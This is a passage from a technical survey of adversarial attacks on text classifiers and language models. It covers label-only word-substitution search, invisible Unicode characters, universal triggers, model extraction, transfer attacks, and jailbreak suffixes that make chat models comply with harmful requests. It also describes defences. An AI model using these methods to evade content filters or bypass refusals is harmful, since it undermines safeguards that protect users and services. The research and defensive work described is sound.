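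The benefit also depended on the model being attacked. On the same reviews, the method that needed the fewest queries reduced the number by 28% for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only from 430 to 415 for Llama 3, a more recent one. These figures are much lower than TextFooler's 1,134, but most of that difference does not come from the new selection methods, since plain deletion needed only 425 queries. Belde and colleagues took their substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary that probably offers far fewer than 50 for most words, and averaged only over successful attacks.

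### Searching with labels alone

If the victim returns only a label, the attacker learns almost nothing by deleting one word at a time, because the label hardly ever changes. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* therefore starts from a text that the victim already gets wrong. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe the procedure that has since become common. The attacker swaps randomly chosen words for random synonyms until the label changes. This usually alters the text much more than necessary, so the attacker restores the original words one at a time, keeping each one that leaves the label wrong. The attacker then looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still different.

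Suppose an attacker swaps eight words in a 20-word review before the label changes, then tries to restore each original word and finds that five can be restored without losing the new label. With one query after each swap and each attempted restoration, the attacker uses 16 queries and ends with three changed words. Lowd and Meek's search against linear spam filters undid changes in much the same way, but its guarantee relied on every word having a fixed weight. In a neural network, whether a word can be restored may depend on the order in which the attacker restores the others.

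The 2020 attack refined its starting text with a genetic search, which, according to Guo and colleagues, takes many queries and can get stuck. Later attacks estimate which direction of change would help and follow it, but they tend not to revisit a word position once they have settled it. Guo and colleagues' attack, LBA, repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes a new synonym. Before querying the victim model, it rates the proposal by its similarity to the original, its grammar and fluency, and how often changes at that position have so far coincided with a wrong label. LBA is more likely to send higher-rated proposals to the victim model.

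Guo and colleagues compared several attacks under fixed query limits. On short film reviews, with BERT as the target model and a limit of 50 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded 90.7% of the time and TextFooler 13.7%, even though TextFooler also used the model's scores. TextFooler did worse because it first queries the original review and then a copy with each word deleted. For a 20-word review this takes 21 queries, and the remaining 29 may not be enough to test the candidate replacements for even one word. A label-only attack can change many words at once and may succeed within the first ten queries. With a limit of 150 queries the gap was smaller, with the label-only attacks succeeding 94.6% of the time and TextFooler 73.2%.

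The label-only attacks gained this speed by changing more of the text. With 50 queries, the 2020 attack changed 31.0% of the words in these reviews, while the best of the older methods changed 21.6% and LBA changed 14.0%. All of them had the same success rate because Guo and colleagues gave them the same method for finding the first misclassified text. LBA's advantage is therefore that it gets closer to the original text with the same number of queries. None of the older label-only attacks got below 14.4% even with 150 queries, so by this measure LBA needed about a third as many. On longer Yelp reviews, LBA changed 8.2% of the words with 200 queries, and the best older method changed 11.3% with 600.

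*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) again starts from the original text. It looks for a small set of words such that the label rarely changes while they stay, whatever happens to the others. To test a set, the attacker keeps its words, randomly blanks out some of the others and checks whether the label changes. The attacker uses a statistical procedure to choose which sets to test further, which may use up to 80% of the budget, and then replaces the words in the best set with synonyms. Because PivotAttack tests words in combination, it can find pairs that matter only together.

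With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of the short film reviews and changed 5.9% of the words. The best of seven other label-only attacks succeeded on 41.3%. On Yelp reviews, PivotAttack succeeded on only 9.7%, no better than one of the older attacks, and that older attack did slightly better on Amazon reviews. Yelp reviews average 133 words and Amazon reviews 79, so 100 queries are too few to test each word of an average Yelp review once and barely enough for an average Amazon review.

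In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run three existing label-only attacks one after another, because they noticed that different attacks succeed on different texts. They do not try to save queries, and the three attacks share a budget of 1,000. If the first attack fails on a text, the second starts again from the original. The researchers chose the attacks and their order once, using 100 film reviews and a BERT model of their own, then used the same sequence on every other victim. On Yelp reviews classified by a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, OASIS succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the best single attack. On this victim's other three datasets, the gain was 4.5 percentage points on one and less than one point on the other two.

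| Attack | Access | Victim | Texts | Queries | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (2019) | Scores | BERT | Short film reviews | 166 on average | 87% | 16.7% |
| Sentence-first selection (2025) | Scores | DistilBERT | Long film reviews | 362 on average | 98% | 9% |
| LBA (2026) | Labels | BERT | Short film reviews | At most 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| LBA (2026) | Labels | BERT | Short film reviews | At most 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% |
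| PivotAttack (2026) | Labels | BERT | Short film reviews | At most 100 | 47.5% | 5.9% |
| PivotAttack (2026) | Labels | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Short film reviews | At most 100 | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| OASIS (2026) | Labels | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yelp reviews | At most 1,000 | 64.2% | 4.7% |

LBA succeeds almost twice as often as PivotAttack when both have 100 queries against BERT on the same collection of short reviews. Much of the difference probably comes from how each paper defines success. PivotAttack skips any text in which too many words differ from the original, and OASIS rejects any text with more than 10% of its words changed. LBA counts every text that gets the wrong label and reports the share of changed words separately. An attacker willing to rewrite an eighth of a review can therefore expect a success rate close to LBA's, but the rate should be closer to PivotAttack's if the changes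 have to go unnoticed.

### Small classifiers and larger models

BERT and DistilBERT are small by current standards, and the researchers had fine-tuned each for a single task. The evidence on larger models is more limited. With 50 queries on the short film reviews, LBA's success rate was 89.6% against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and 71.7% against a model that Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o. It is not clear which model this was, because the version name they give belongs to a small speech-generating model. With 200 queries on Yelp reviews, LBA's success rate was 50.7% against the model they call GPT-4o and 97.1% against BERT. Its successful attacks changed 22.3% of the words in the Yelp reviews for the former, compared with 8.2% for BERT.

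Liang and colleagues tested PivotAttack on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 16.1% of the time when they prompted the model to classify Yelp reviews without fine-tuning it, and 3.9% of the time after they fine-tuned it for the task. Their most striking result is a 93.5% success rate against the model without fine-tuning on a task of sorting questions into ten topics. But the model sorted only 23.7% of those questions correctly before the attack, and the answers of a classifier that is mostly guessing are easy to change.

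None of the attacked models is a recent frontier model. The newest commercial one is GPT-4.1. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed the changes on a surrogate model, then queried GPT-4.1 once per text. They also point out that a chatbot used as a classifier may not answer with one of the labels it was given. Asked to choose from a list of emotions that includes "joy", it may answer "happy", and the attacker then has to decide whether the label has changed.

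### What the attacker needs

These attacks need the victim model to return an output for every query. Guo and colleagues say that most real services do not return scores, which would rule out TextFooler and the methods of Belde and colleagues. But withholding scores is a weak defence by itself, because the label-only attacks did well with 50 queries.

Limiting the number of queries hinders attackers more. In 2020, Zang and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent per query, and each query took about a second. At those rates, LBA's 50 queries would take less than a minute and cost ten cents, while TextFooler's average of 4,403 queries for a news article would take 73 minutes and cost almost nine dollars. If the service allowed each account 100 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need more than six weeks for that article. Long searches also send the service many nearly identical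 texts, which makes the attacker easier to detect, as Guo and colleagues note.

A longer text gives the attacker more words to change, and each change is a smaller part of the whole. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of film reviews but on only 70% of the SNLI sentences, which average nine words. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to at most a quarter of the words, or two words in a nine-word sentence. A 10% limit allows no changes in a sentence with fewer than ten words, and Liang and colleagues left such sentences out of one of their test sets. But long texts also take more queries to search. Limited to 100 queries, PivotAttack had much less success fooling BERT on Yelp reviews than on short film reviews. TextFooler, which had no fixed budget and used 827 queries on average, reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 6.6%, lower than on the short reviews.

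## Whether the altered text still means the same, 2020 to 2026

TextFooler changed a review praising a film as a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one about a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and it is hard to call the new prediction wrong. In another attack, BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive when advice to skip "the film" became advice to skip "the films", which is plainly an error. The usual attack success rate counts both as successes, although only the second exposes a fault in the model.

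Both examples come from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020). They wanted researchers to state which constraints an altered text must meet, and proposed four kinds. The text may have to keep its meaning, contain no new grammatical errors, stay close to the original when compared character by character, or not make a reader suspect tampering.

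### Stricter rules for synonyms

Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers altered texts next to the originals and asked whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each pair. Texts altered by TextFooler scored 3.28 on average, and those altered by the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues scored 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree".

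Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler. Their judges rated each altered text as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average score on short film reviews was 0.91 out of 1. Part of the gap probably comes from asking judges about similarity. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the one word that differs reverses the meaning.

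To find out how often the attack works when the meaning has to survive, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. These filters compare embeddings by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler accepted a replacement word with a similarity of only 0.5 to the original. Crowd workers judged pairs of words, and their answers led Morris and colleagues to raise the limit to 0.9. They then generated texts with various limits on the similarity of whole passages, and found that people on average agreed that the meaning was the same at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker, which had found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's output.

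| Texts | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

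The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two filters, success went back up to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

The limits mark the point where people agree on average, so they also block some harmless changes. For example, they blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which leaves the review about as lukewarm as before. The limits therefore don't show that nearly all of TextFooler's original successes were invalid.

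The same experiments allow a fairer comparison of TextFooler with the genetic search, because the two had originally used different filters. With TextFooler's filters on both, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time on short film reviews and TextFooler's search 91.1%. With the strict filters, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler had looked stronger because its filters were looser. Its search used far fewer queries, though, averaging 27 with the strict filters, against 4,432 for the genetic search.

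The strict version of TextFooler also did poorly against models that grade machine translations. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), its highest success rate against any of them was 22%.

### What readers make of the altered texts

A text can lose some of its meaning without changing the right answer. A garbled review may still be obviously positive or negative, which is all a sentiment classifier has to recognise. To test this, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023) ran nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT classifiers of film and business reviews and recruited 378 people to judge the results. Each person read five altered and five original texts, never two versions of the same one, and decided whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

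People gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the other 28.1%, but that figure is too high, because people also mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts. The alterations seem to account for about 17 of the 28.1 percentage points.

The attacks behind this average also differ widely. People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, not significantly different from 88.8% for the originals, even though they rated these texts only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. Most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment therefore look like real errors by the model. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, people's accuracy was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. Both attacks take their substitutes from a language model, and BAE hides the original word from that model, so the substitute can easily be an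 antonym.

Attack papers usually report the share of words changed as a sign of quality, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between this share and whether people chose the right label. One badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a review. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a more direct measure, a "real" success rate that counts an altered text only if human annotators judge that it kept its meaning. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 of 100 texts and annotators accept 60 of the 90, its real success rate is 60%. The drawback of this measure is the cost of paying annotators.

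Human studies disagree on the separate question of whether readers notice the tampering. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. Suspicion rose with the number of words changed, and the sample included as many texts with 35–40% of their words changed as texts with lighter changes, or as many as the attacks produced if there were fewer. Without this selection, the altered texts would probably have aroused less suspicion on average.

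Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, found a much smaller difference. Crowd workers rated about 600 short film reviews, and four altered versions of each, from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, which was not quite significantly different from the originals. People gave a 4 or a 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals.

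Tonni and colleagues point out that if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, people suspected 71% of the altered texts, which is closer to the earlier survey's 60.3%. But by that standard people also suspected 61% of the originals, almost three times the share in the earlier survey, so the results still do not match. The raters also disagreed a lot. Of the 315 texts rated by three people, only 43 got the same score from all three.

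### Whether the attacker needs to go unnoticed

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that most real attackers don't care whether their changes show. Someone posting abuse wants the post to get through the filter and the target to understand it. A spammer needs the message to arrive and have its effect, and nobody compares it with the original. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing fluently.

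This allows changes that readers notice, but the meaning must still survive, and the word-replacement attacks did badly on that too. Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers with label-only access and had annotators score how much of the harmful meaning remained, from 0 to 2. On abusive posts, BERT-Attack scored 0.35 and TextFooler 0.87, because the synonyms had often removed the insult. Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, scored 1.98. It uses tricks they had seen on social media or heard about from practitioners, such as splitting a word with a space, swapping two letters, or adding friendly words at the end. On one collection of hateful tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries.

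That result needs a caveat, because ROCKET added 180 copies of a friendly word to tweets that averaged 14 words. This comes to more than 1,000 characters, too long for an ordinary tweet, and a rule against repeating a word would catch it. Spam, the obvious example of a message that only has to work, was also one of the hardest targets. None of the attacks succeeded on more than 6.5% of the emails in either of two spam collections. (ROCKET padded these emails with a punctuation mark, so the result does not rule out the innocent words that Lowd and Meek's spammers used.)

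The argument is convincing when the reader is an accomplice, or a victim who will understand the message anyway. Morris and colleagues themselves gave the example of people who download a pirated document, know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and don't mind. The argument is much weaker when the reader has to be deceived. A phishing email has to look genuine, as Tonni and colleagues point out, and a fake review has to pass for a customer's. Misspellings don't easily solve this, since their raters found texts with altered characters more suspicious (2.55) than TextFooler's. Chen and colleagues concede that fluent spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants.

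The argument also doesn't help a researcher who wants to show that a model is unreliable. An attacker may accept any text that achieves their goal, but the researcher must know the right answer to claim that the model made an error.

### Changes the reader cannot see

Some attacks avoid the dispute by leaving the visible text unchanged. A computer stores each character as a number, according to a standard called Unicode. Different numbers can produce the same shape on the screen, and some produce no shape at all, so two texts that look the same to a person can reach the model as different numbers. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to exploit this.

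| Change | What the reader sees | What the model gets | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character inside a word | The normal word | Fragments of the word, or a token for unknown text | Remove invisible characters |
| Lookalike letter from another alphabet | The same or nearly the same letter | A rare token or an unknown one | Replace it with the usual letter |
| Codes that reverse the reading direction | Characters in the normal order | Characters in the order in which the computer stores them | Rearrange them into the displayed order |
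| Extra character followed by a deletion code | The normal word | The word with the extra character still in it | Carry out the deletion |

These changes work because the tokeniser has a fixed list of tokens. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical but are different characters, so a familiar word spelled with the Cyrillic letter no longer matches its usual token. When Boucher and colleagues made this swap in "paypal", Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father". Reordering can make the model process a different message from the one displayed. They stored the account number in a request for money backwards, with codes that made it display as 1234, and the number appeared as 4321 in the translation.

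Boucher and colleagues used a genetic search to decide where to put the changes, which could take more than 300 queries per text. A single change noticeably reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three were enough to make most of them useless. In one test, the attacker tried to force a particular answer from a RoBERTa model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. With five changes, the best kind of attack succeeded 80.0% of the time with score access and 79.6% with labels alone. (About a third would have succeeded with no changes, because the target was sometimes the answer the model already gave.)

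They also attacked three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's Azure translator, and Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic comments. All three were vulnerable, but the tests used only 20 sentences for each translator and 50 for Perspective. Texts designed against one translator also worked against the other, so an attacker might not need to query the target.

A single invisible change is not especially powerful. On the sentence-pair task, it took ten to match the success rates of earlier attacks that used visible changes. But an attacker can keep adding invisible changes without altering what a reader sees.

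Criminals were using such characters before researchers tested them on neural models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing campaign from late 2018 that put zero-width characters inside malicious links to get them past Microsoft's protection for Office 365. But the characters have to reach the model intact. Most programs drop deleted text when someone copies and pastes it, so an attacker who uses deletion codes generally has to submit the text directly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that a messaging app corrupted the reordering code before the text was sent, so the paper's attacks on spam filters could use only invisible characters and lookalikes.

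### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

A developer can stop most of these attacks by normalising the input, which means converting it to a standard form before it reaches the tokeniser. The developer has to carry out any deletions and put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, because discarding unusual characters is not enough. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models that Boucher and colleagues tested, probably because their tokenisers ignored them, but reordering and deletion codes still worked on those models. If a tokeniser ignores a backspace, the letter that the backspace should have erased stays in the word.

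Lookalike letters are the hardest to undo because Unicode has so many characters that it is difficult to list all the substitutes. Some suspicious codes also have legitimate uses. Text that mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew may need codes for reading direction, and one of the invisible characters controls whether neighbouring letters join.

A more general defence is to turn the text into an image and have a program read the characters back, so that the model gets only what a person would see. When Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation model, it stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack, and most of the lookalike attacks. But the program also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the model's translation score by 6.2% when there was no attack.

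Boucher and colleagues did not test chatbots, and their success rates may not apply to the large language models of 2026. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) adapts all four kinds of change to program code that GPT models interpret. A programmer who pastes such code into a chatbot could be asking about something different from what appears on the screen.

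## Phrases that work on any input and attacks built on a copied model, 2019 to 2026

Word-replacement attacks have to search again for every text, often with hundreds of queries. But some short phrases make a model fail on a large share of inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) called these phrases universal adversarial triggers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They exploit a weakness that comes from ordinary training, whereas a backdoor's trigger has to be planted. Once an attacker has found such a phrase, anyone can paste it into a text without querying the victim model, which would suit an attacker who gets only one try.

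### Choosing the words of a universal trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews as negative. The attacker collects some positive reviews and looks for the phrase a that minimises

E_x [ L(ỹ, f(a; x)) ],

where x is a review, f(a; x) is the model's output when the phrase comes before the review, and ỹ is the target label, here negative. L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the target label a low probability, and E_x is the average over the reviews.

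There are far too many phrases to try them all. The search starts with a filler, such as "the" repeated three times, and improves it one word at a time. For each word, the attacker computes the gradient g, which shows how the average loss would respond to a small increase in each number of the word's embedding. Replacing the word's embedding e with another token's embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

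(e′ − e) · g.

Since e · g is the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank candidates by e′ · g, lowest first. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, with g = (0.5, −0.2) and e = (1, 1), then e · g would be 0.3. A candidate at (−1, 2) has a dot product of −0.9 and should lower the loss by 1.2, while one at (2, 1) has a dot product of 0.8 and should raise it by 0.5. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way needs only one gradient, which takes much less computation than running the model once per candidate.

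The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a replacement word's embedding may be far from the original's. The attacker therefore runs the model on the best candidates, perhaps 20, and keeps those that actually lower the loss.

### What the triggers did

Wallace and colleagues first attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews. They excluded words that express sentiment, because adding "amazing" to a negative review would prove little. Three unrelated words at the start of each review lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and three others lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews at 46% for one word and 13% for ten. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports similar results for DistilBERT, whose accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.2% to 2.4%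 with five added tokens.

On SNLI sentence pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding any one of the five most effective words before the second sentence cut the accuracy of three models from about 90% to below 2%. The most effective word was a negative pronoun, which might seem to change the sentence's meaning, but an unrelated sports noun worked nearly as well.

Each of these words occurs unusually often in training examples whose second sentence contradicts the first, and the models had learned to treat it as a sign of contradiction. Wallace and colleagues could find effective words just by counting how often words occurred with each label, so an attacker with the training data may not need a model. The attack lowered accuracy much less on pairs that really were contradictory, by 8 to 19 percentage points on average. To get these pairs wrong, a model has to decide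 that the second sentence follows from the first. The models tended to decide this when the two sentences shared many words, and a fixed trigger cannot create that overlap.

For question answering, the trigger contained a false answer, and an attack counted as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer. The triggers worked on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 32% of "why" questions. The attacker could often substitute a different false answer without changing the other words and have about the same success.

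Most of these triggers are easy to spot because they are gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a way to generate triggers that look natural to people and are therefore harder to filter out. Wallace and colleagues also used the replacement rule to choose the words of the poisoned training examples for their James Bond backdoor.

### Getting gradients from a copy

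A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients on the victim model, but can compute them on a surrogate and rely on the resulting attack transferring to the victim. Wallace and colleagues found their SNLI words using two models and tested them on a third, which did just as badly on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. The question-answering triggers transferred less well. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, triggers made for one model worked 46% of the time on that model and an average of 15% of the time on three others.

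An attacker who can query the victim can build a closer surrogate by recording its answers and training a copy on them. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, did this using random sequences of words as queries. Each copy cost a few hundred dollars and performed only slightly worse than the original. This worked because the victim and the copy both started from a public pretrained model such as BERT, so the attacker had to copy only what the victim had learned in fine-tuning.

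In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used such copies to attack the original models. They copied a BERT classifier of news topics by querying it with 112,000 texts from other news sources, which would have cost $112 at Google's prices. The copy was right 90.5% of the time and the original 94.5%. They then used the copy's gradients to choose which words to misspell, and 47.5% of the resulting texts fooled the original. The figure was 25.6% for the best of three attacks that used the same copy without gradients.

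When the service returned only labels, 33.0% of the misspelled texts still fooled it. Adding a lot of noise to its probabilities lowered this to 20.0%, but also reduced the service's accuracy to 76.4%.

### Copying a translation service

A translation service returns a sentence but no probabilities. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, showed that this output is enough to build a copy of the service. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a model on each service's German translations. They then used the replacement rule to attack the copies and sent the successful inputs to the real services.

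They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. On news text, each copy was within 0.5 points of its original. The copies also resembled the originals in detail. The BLEU score between a copy's output and the original's was 66 to 69, while two models that Wallace, Stern and Song trained on identical data, with different random starting points, scored 62 against each other. (That comparison is loose, because those two models translated from German to English.)

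Collecting the data would have cost $12,803 through Google's paid interface or $6,000 through Bing's. Using a free web demo instead would take 6,207 machine hours at five seconds per sentence, or about $10 on the cheapest rented computers. One machine would need more than eight months, but an attacker could rent many at once. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

Wallace, Stern and Song tried two targeted attacks on machine translation. In the first, they changed a few words of the input to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. In the second, they scrambled a hostile sentence into nonsense that the model still translated as if it were the original.

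| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of the service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| BLEU of the copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| Opposite word: success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Opposite word: share of those that transferred | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Hostile nonsense: success on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Hostile nonsense: share of those that transferred | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

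The transfer rates count only inputs that had already fooled the copy. The opposite-word attack fooled the copy of Google's system on 87.5% of sentences, and 22.0% of those also fooled Google, which is about 19% of all the sentences tried. This is low compared with the success rates on the copies, but an attacker who needs only one bad translation can try many sentences.

Attacks should transfer more easily when any error counts, because the copy and the original can then make different errors. Wallace, Stern and Song found a phrase that disrupted Systran's translation of whatever came before it. The translations with and without the phrase had a BLEU score of 5.5 against each other, compared with about 60 when they added random tokens instead. This looks like much stronger transfer than in the table, but the measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Another phrase made Bing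 leave out both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

Attacks built on the copy, which was trained on Google's translations, transferred to Google about twice as often as attacks built on a model trained on human translations. Wallace, Stern and Song found that 8.8% of the latter transferred.

### Misleading the copy

To make copying harder, Wallace, Stern and Song had the service sometimes return a translation other than its first choice. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternatives and discards those that are too far from its original translation. For each remaining alternative, it computes the gradient that a copy would get by training on it. The service returns the alternative whose gradient points furthest away from that of the original translation, which steers the copy's training in the wrong direction. The service has no access to the copy's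 parameters, so it computes the gradients on ten saved versions of a model of its own in place of the copy.

In a simulation, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. At its strictest setting, it reduced the transfer of hostile nonsense from 38% to 27%. No defence against copying could be expected to reduce transfer to zero, since attacks transferred 11.5% of the time between two models trained on separate halves of the data. The defence therefore prevents less than half of the extra transfer that copying causes, while lowering the service's translation quality and requiring it to compute 100 translations and their gradients for every request.

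### Which surrogates work best

When an attacker cannot copy the victim, the choice of surrogate matters more. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 models. They first measured how often attacks transferred between two models that differed only in their random starting point. They then changed one aspect of the surrogate at a time and measured how much the transfer rate fell. With a greedy word-replacement attack, the losses in percentage points were:

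| What differs from the victim | News topics | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (characters, pieces of words or whole words) | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The order was the same with a genetic search, but no loss exceeded five points, so the surrogate's design matters much less for some attacks than for others. Transfer also depended on direction. On news, attacks designed on BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while the reverse attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models base their predictions on more of the words, so changing a few has less effect.

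Using several surrogates at once also helps, because an attack that has to fool them all is more likely to exploit something they have in common and less likely to rely partly on one model's peculiarities. When Wallace and colleagues made their question-answering triggers with two copies of the same model instead of one, average success on the three unseen models rose from 15% to 21% for "who", "when" and "where" questions. Success on the model originally attacked fell from 46% to 39%. Yuan and colleagues found little further gain beyond six models.

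Yuan and colleagues also used six models to compile a list of word replacements that tended to cause errors in any text. An attacker can apply the list without querying the victim model. It worked on 69.0% of news texts on average across the 63 models, compared with 69.1% for a search that took 176 queries per text. Against BERT-type models, both methods succeeded only about a third of the time. However, the attacker could change up to 30% of the words, and some replacements are poor synonyms. One changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes the review less positive.

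### A transfer attack with ten tries

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four surrogates and weights them differently from run to run to produce varied altered texts. In each run, it replaces more words than its limit allows, then undoes the least useful replacements. It then tests each text's stability by swapping in a few more synonyms. If the surrogates are still likely to be wrong after these swaps, the error probably doesn't depend on one exact wording, and another model may make it too. The attacker sends the ten most promising texts to the victim and succeeds if any of them works.

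The search therefore doesn't use the victim model, but the attacker still gets ten tries per text. An attacker who can submit only one version should expect a lower success rate. An attacker with ten tries also needs to find out which version worked, though the victim's predicted label is enough for that.

| Victim | Texts | Success with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Short film reviews | 70.2% |
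| BERT | News topics | 58.8% |
| BERT | Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.0% |
| BERT | Long film reviews | 99.1% |
| Alibaba's sentiment service | Business reviews (Yelp) | 64.1% |
| Google's sentiment service | Business reviews (Yelp) | 75.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Business reviews (Yelp) | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Business reviews (Yelp) | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | News topics | 32.3% |

On long film reviews, the best of six query-based attacks succeeded against BERT 45.4% of the time with 100 queries. The 100-query limit favors SEP-Attack, because query-based attacks usually need far more queries on texts this long. The results for the commercial services are more impressive, because the attacker knew much less about how those models were trained. But they come from only 100 reviews, and SEP-Attack's lead over the best query-based attack was small on Alibaba's service (64.1% against 59.8%).

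### Suffixes for chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients from small open models to find strings that made a model more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because others had already trained one of the open models, Vicuna, on ChatGPT's output, making it an imitation of the models under attack.

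Later tests found much weaker transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the method on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. Among the open models, transfer was worst to those trained on human or AI preferences between answers. For three of these, strings from the original surrogates did not increase the share of harmful answers. Strings did not transfer reliably even between two sizes of Llama 2.

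Meade and colleagues also trained a copy of a Llama 2 chat model on the original's answers. The copy refused almost as many harmful requests as the original but was much easier to attack, so a string that breaks the copy may fail on the original. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) nevertheless reports that training a surrogate on the target's answers made attacks transfer better in all three model pairs tested.

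*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a reason why matching a model's answers can be enough to build an attack that works on it. If two networks give the same output for every input, an altered text that fools one must fool the other, even if they represent information differently. An attack that directly alters their internal values would usually fail to transfer between them. Real copies match their originals only approximately, and they are least likely to agree on unusual strings.

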